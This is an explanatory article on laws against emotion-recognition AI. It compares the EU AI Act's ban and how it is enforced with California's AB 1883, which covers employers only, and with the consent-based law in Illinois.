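The ban can look inconsistent because it depends on the setting. Someone learning a language at home may use an app that reads emotions, but a school may not require its students to use the same app. The distinction makes sense as a judgement about power rather than accuracy, since the person at home can delete the app. But the same reasoning applies to prisoners, asylum seekers and people claiming benefits, whom the ban doesn't protect unless they are also at work or in education.

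### Enforcement so far

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that, a year after the first prohibitions took effect, authorities had announced no action under any of them. Responsibility for enforcement is spread among many national bodies, and some countries divide it among several.

In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints for using software to analyse customers' emotions in recorded calls without properly informing them. The AI Act's ban would not cover those customers today.

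The consultation on the draft high-risk guidelines closed in July 2026. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year.

### California and Illinois

California's AB 1883 is a narrower ban that covers only employers. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, according to the official text on GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) page. It bars employers from using AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict an individual's emotional state, or to collect neural data (measurements of nervous system activity). The text sets no starting date, but the state's laws generally take effect on 1 January of the following year, which would be 1 January 2027 (*California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*).

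The Californian law goes further than the European one in one respect, because it doesn't require biometric data. Its definition of a surveillance tool includes anything that collects employees' communications, so an employer who used AI to infer workers' moods from their emails would seem to break the Californian law but not the AI Act's ban.

It is weaker in other respects. It protects employees but doesn't mention job applicants, students or customers, and the penalty is at most $500 per violation. It also allows employers to use surveillance tools "to ensure safety", without the limits that the European Commission places on its own safety exception, and it exempts some defence and aviation work that federal rules cover.

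The bill was much broader in May 2026, when the version in the California Assembly's *AB 1883* (2026) analysis also banned employers from drawing conclusions from workers' gait and restricted facial recognition. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* reports that later amendments removed workers' right to sue. The final text leaves enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, although one clause still refers to penalties that an employee may recover.

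Both kinds of argument also appeared in California. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of *AB 1883* (2026) opened with an argument from power, the principle that people should not have to give up privacy to get a job. HRKatha describes a later debate about banning "unreliable" emotion detection without restricting tools that employers use for safety.

Employers' groups still objected. The California Farm Bureau complained in *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) that the bill severely restrained productivity monitoring. That complaint fits the earlier version better than the final one, which allows productivity monitoring that doesn't use AI to infer emotions or collect neural data.

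Illinois relies on consent instead of a ban. Under a law in force since 2020, employers who want AI to analyse an applicant's video interview must tell her beforehand, explain how the software works and get her agreement. She may still feel unable to refuse if she needs the job, and her consent doesn't make the software better at telling whether she is calm, hiding her nerves or uninterested.
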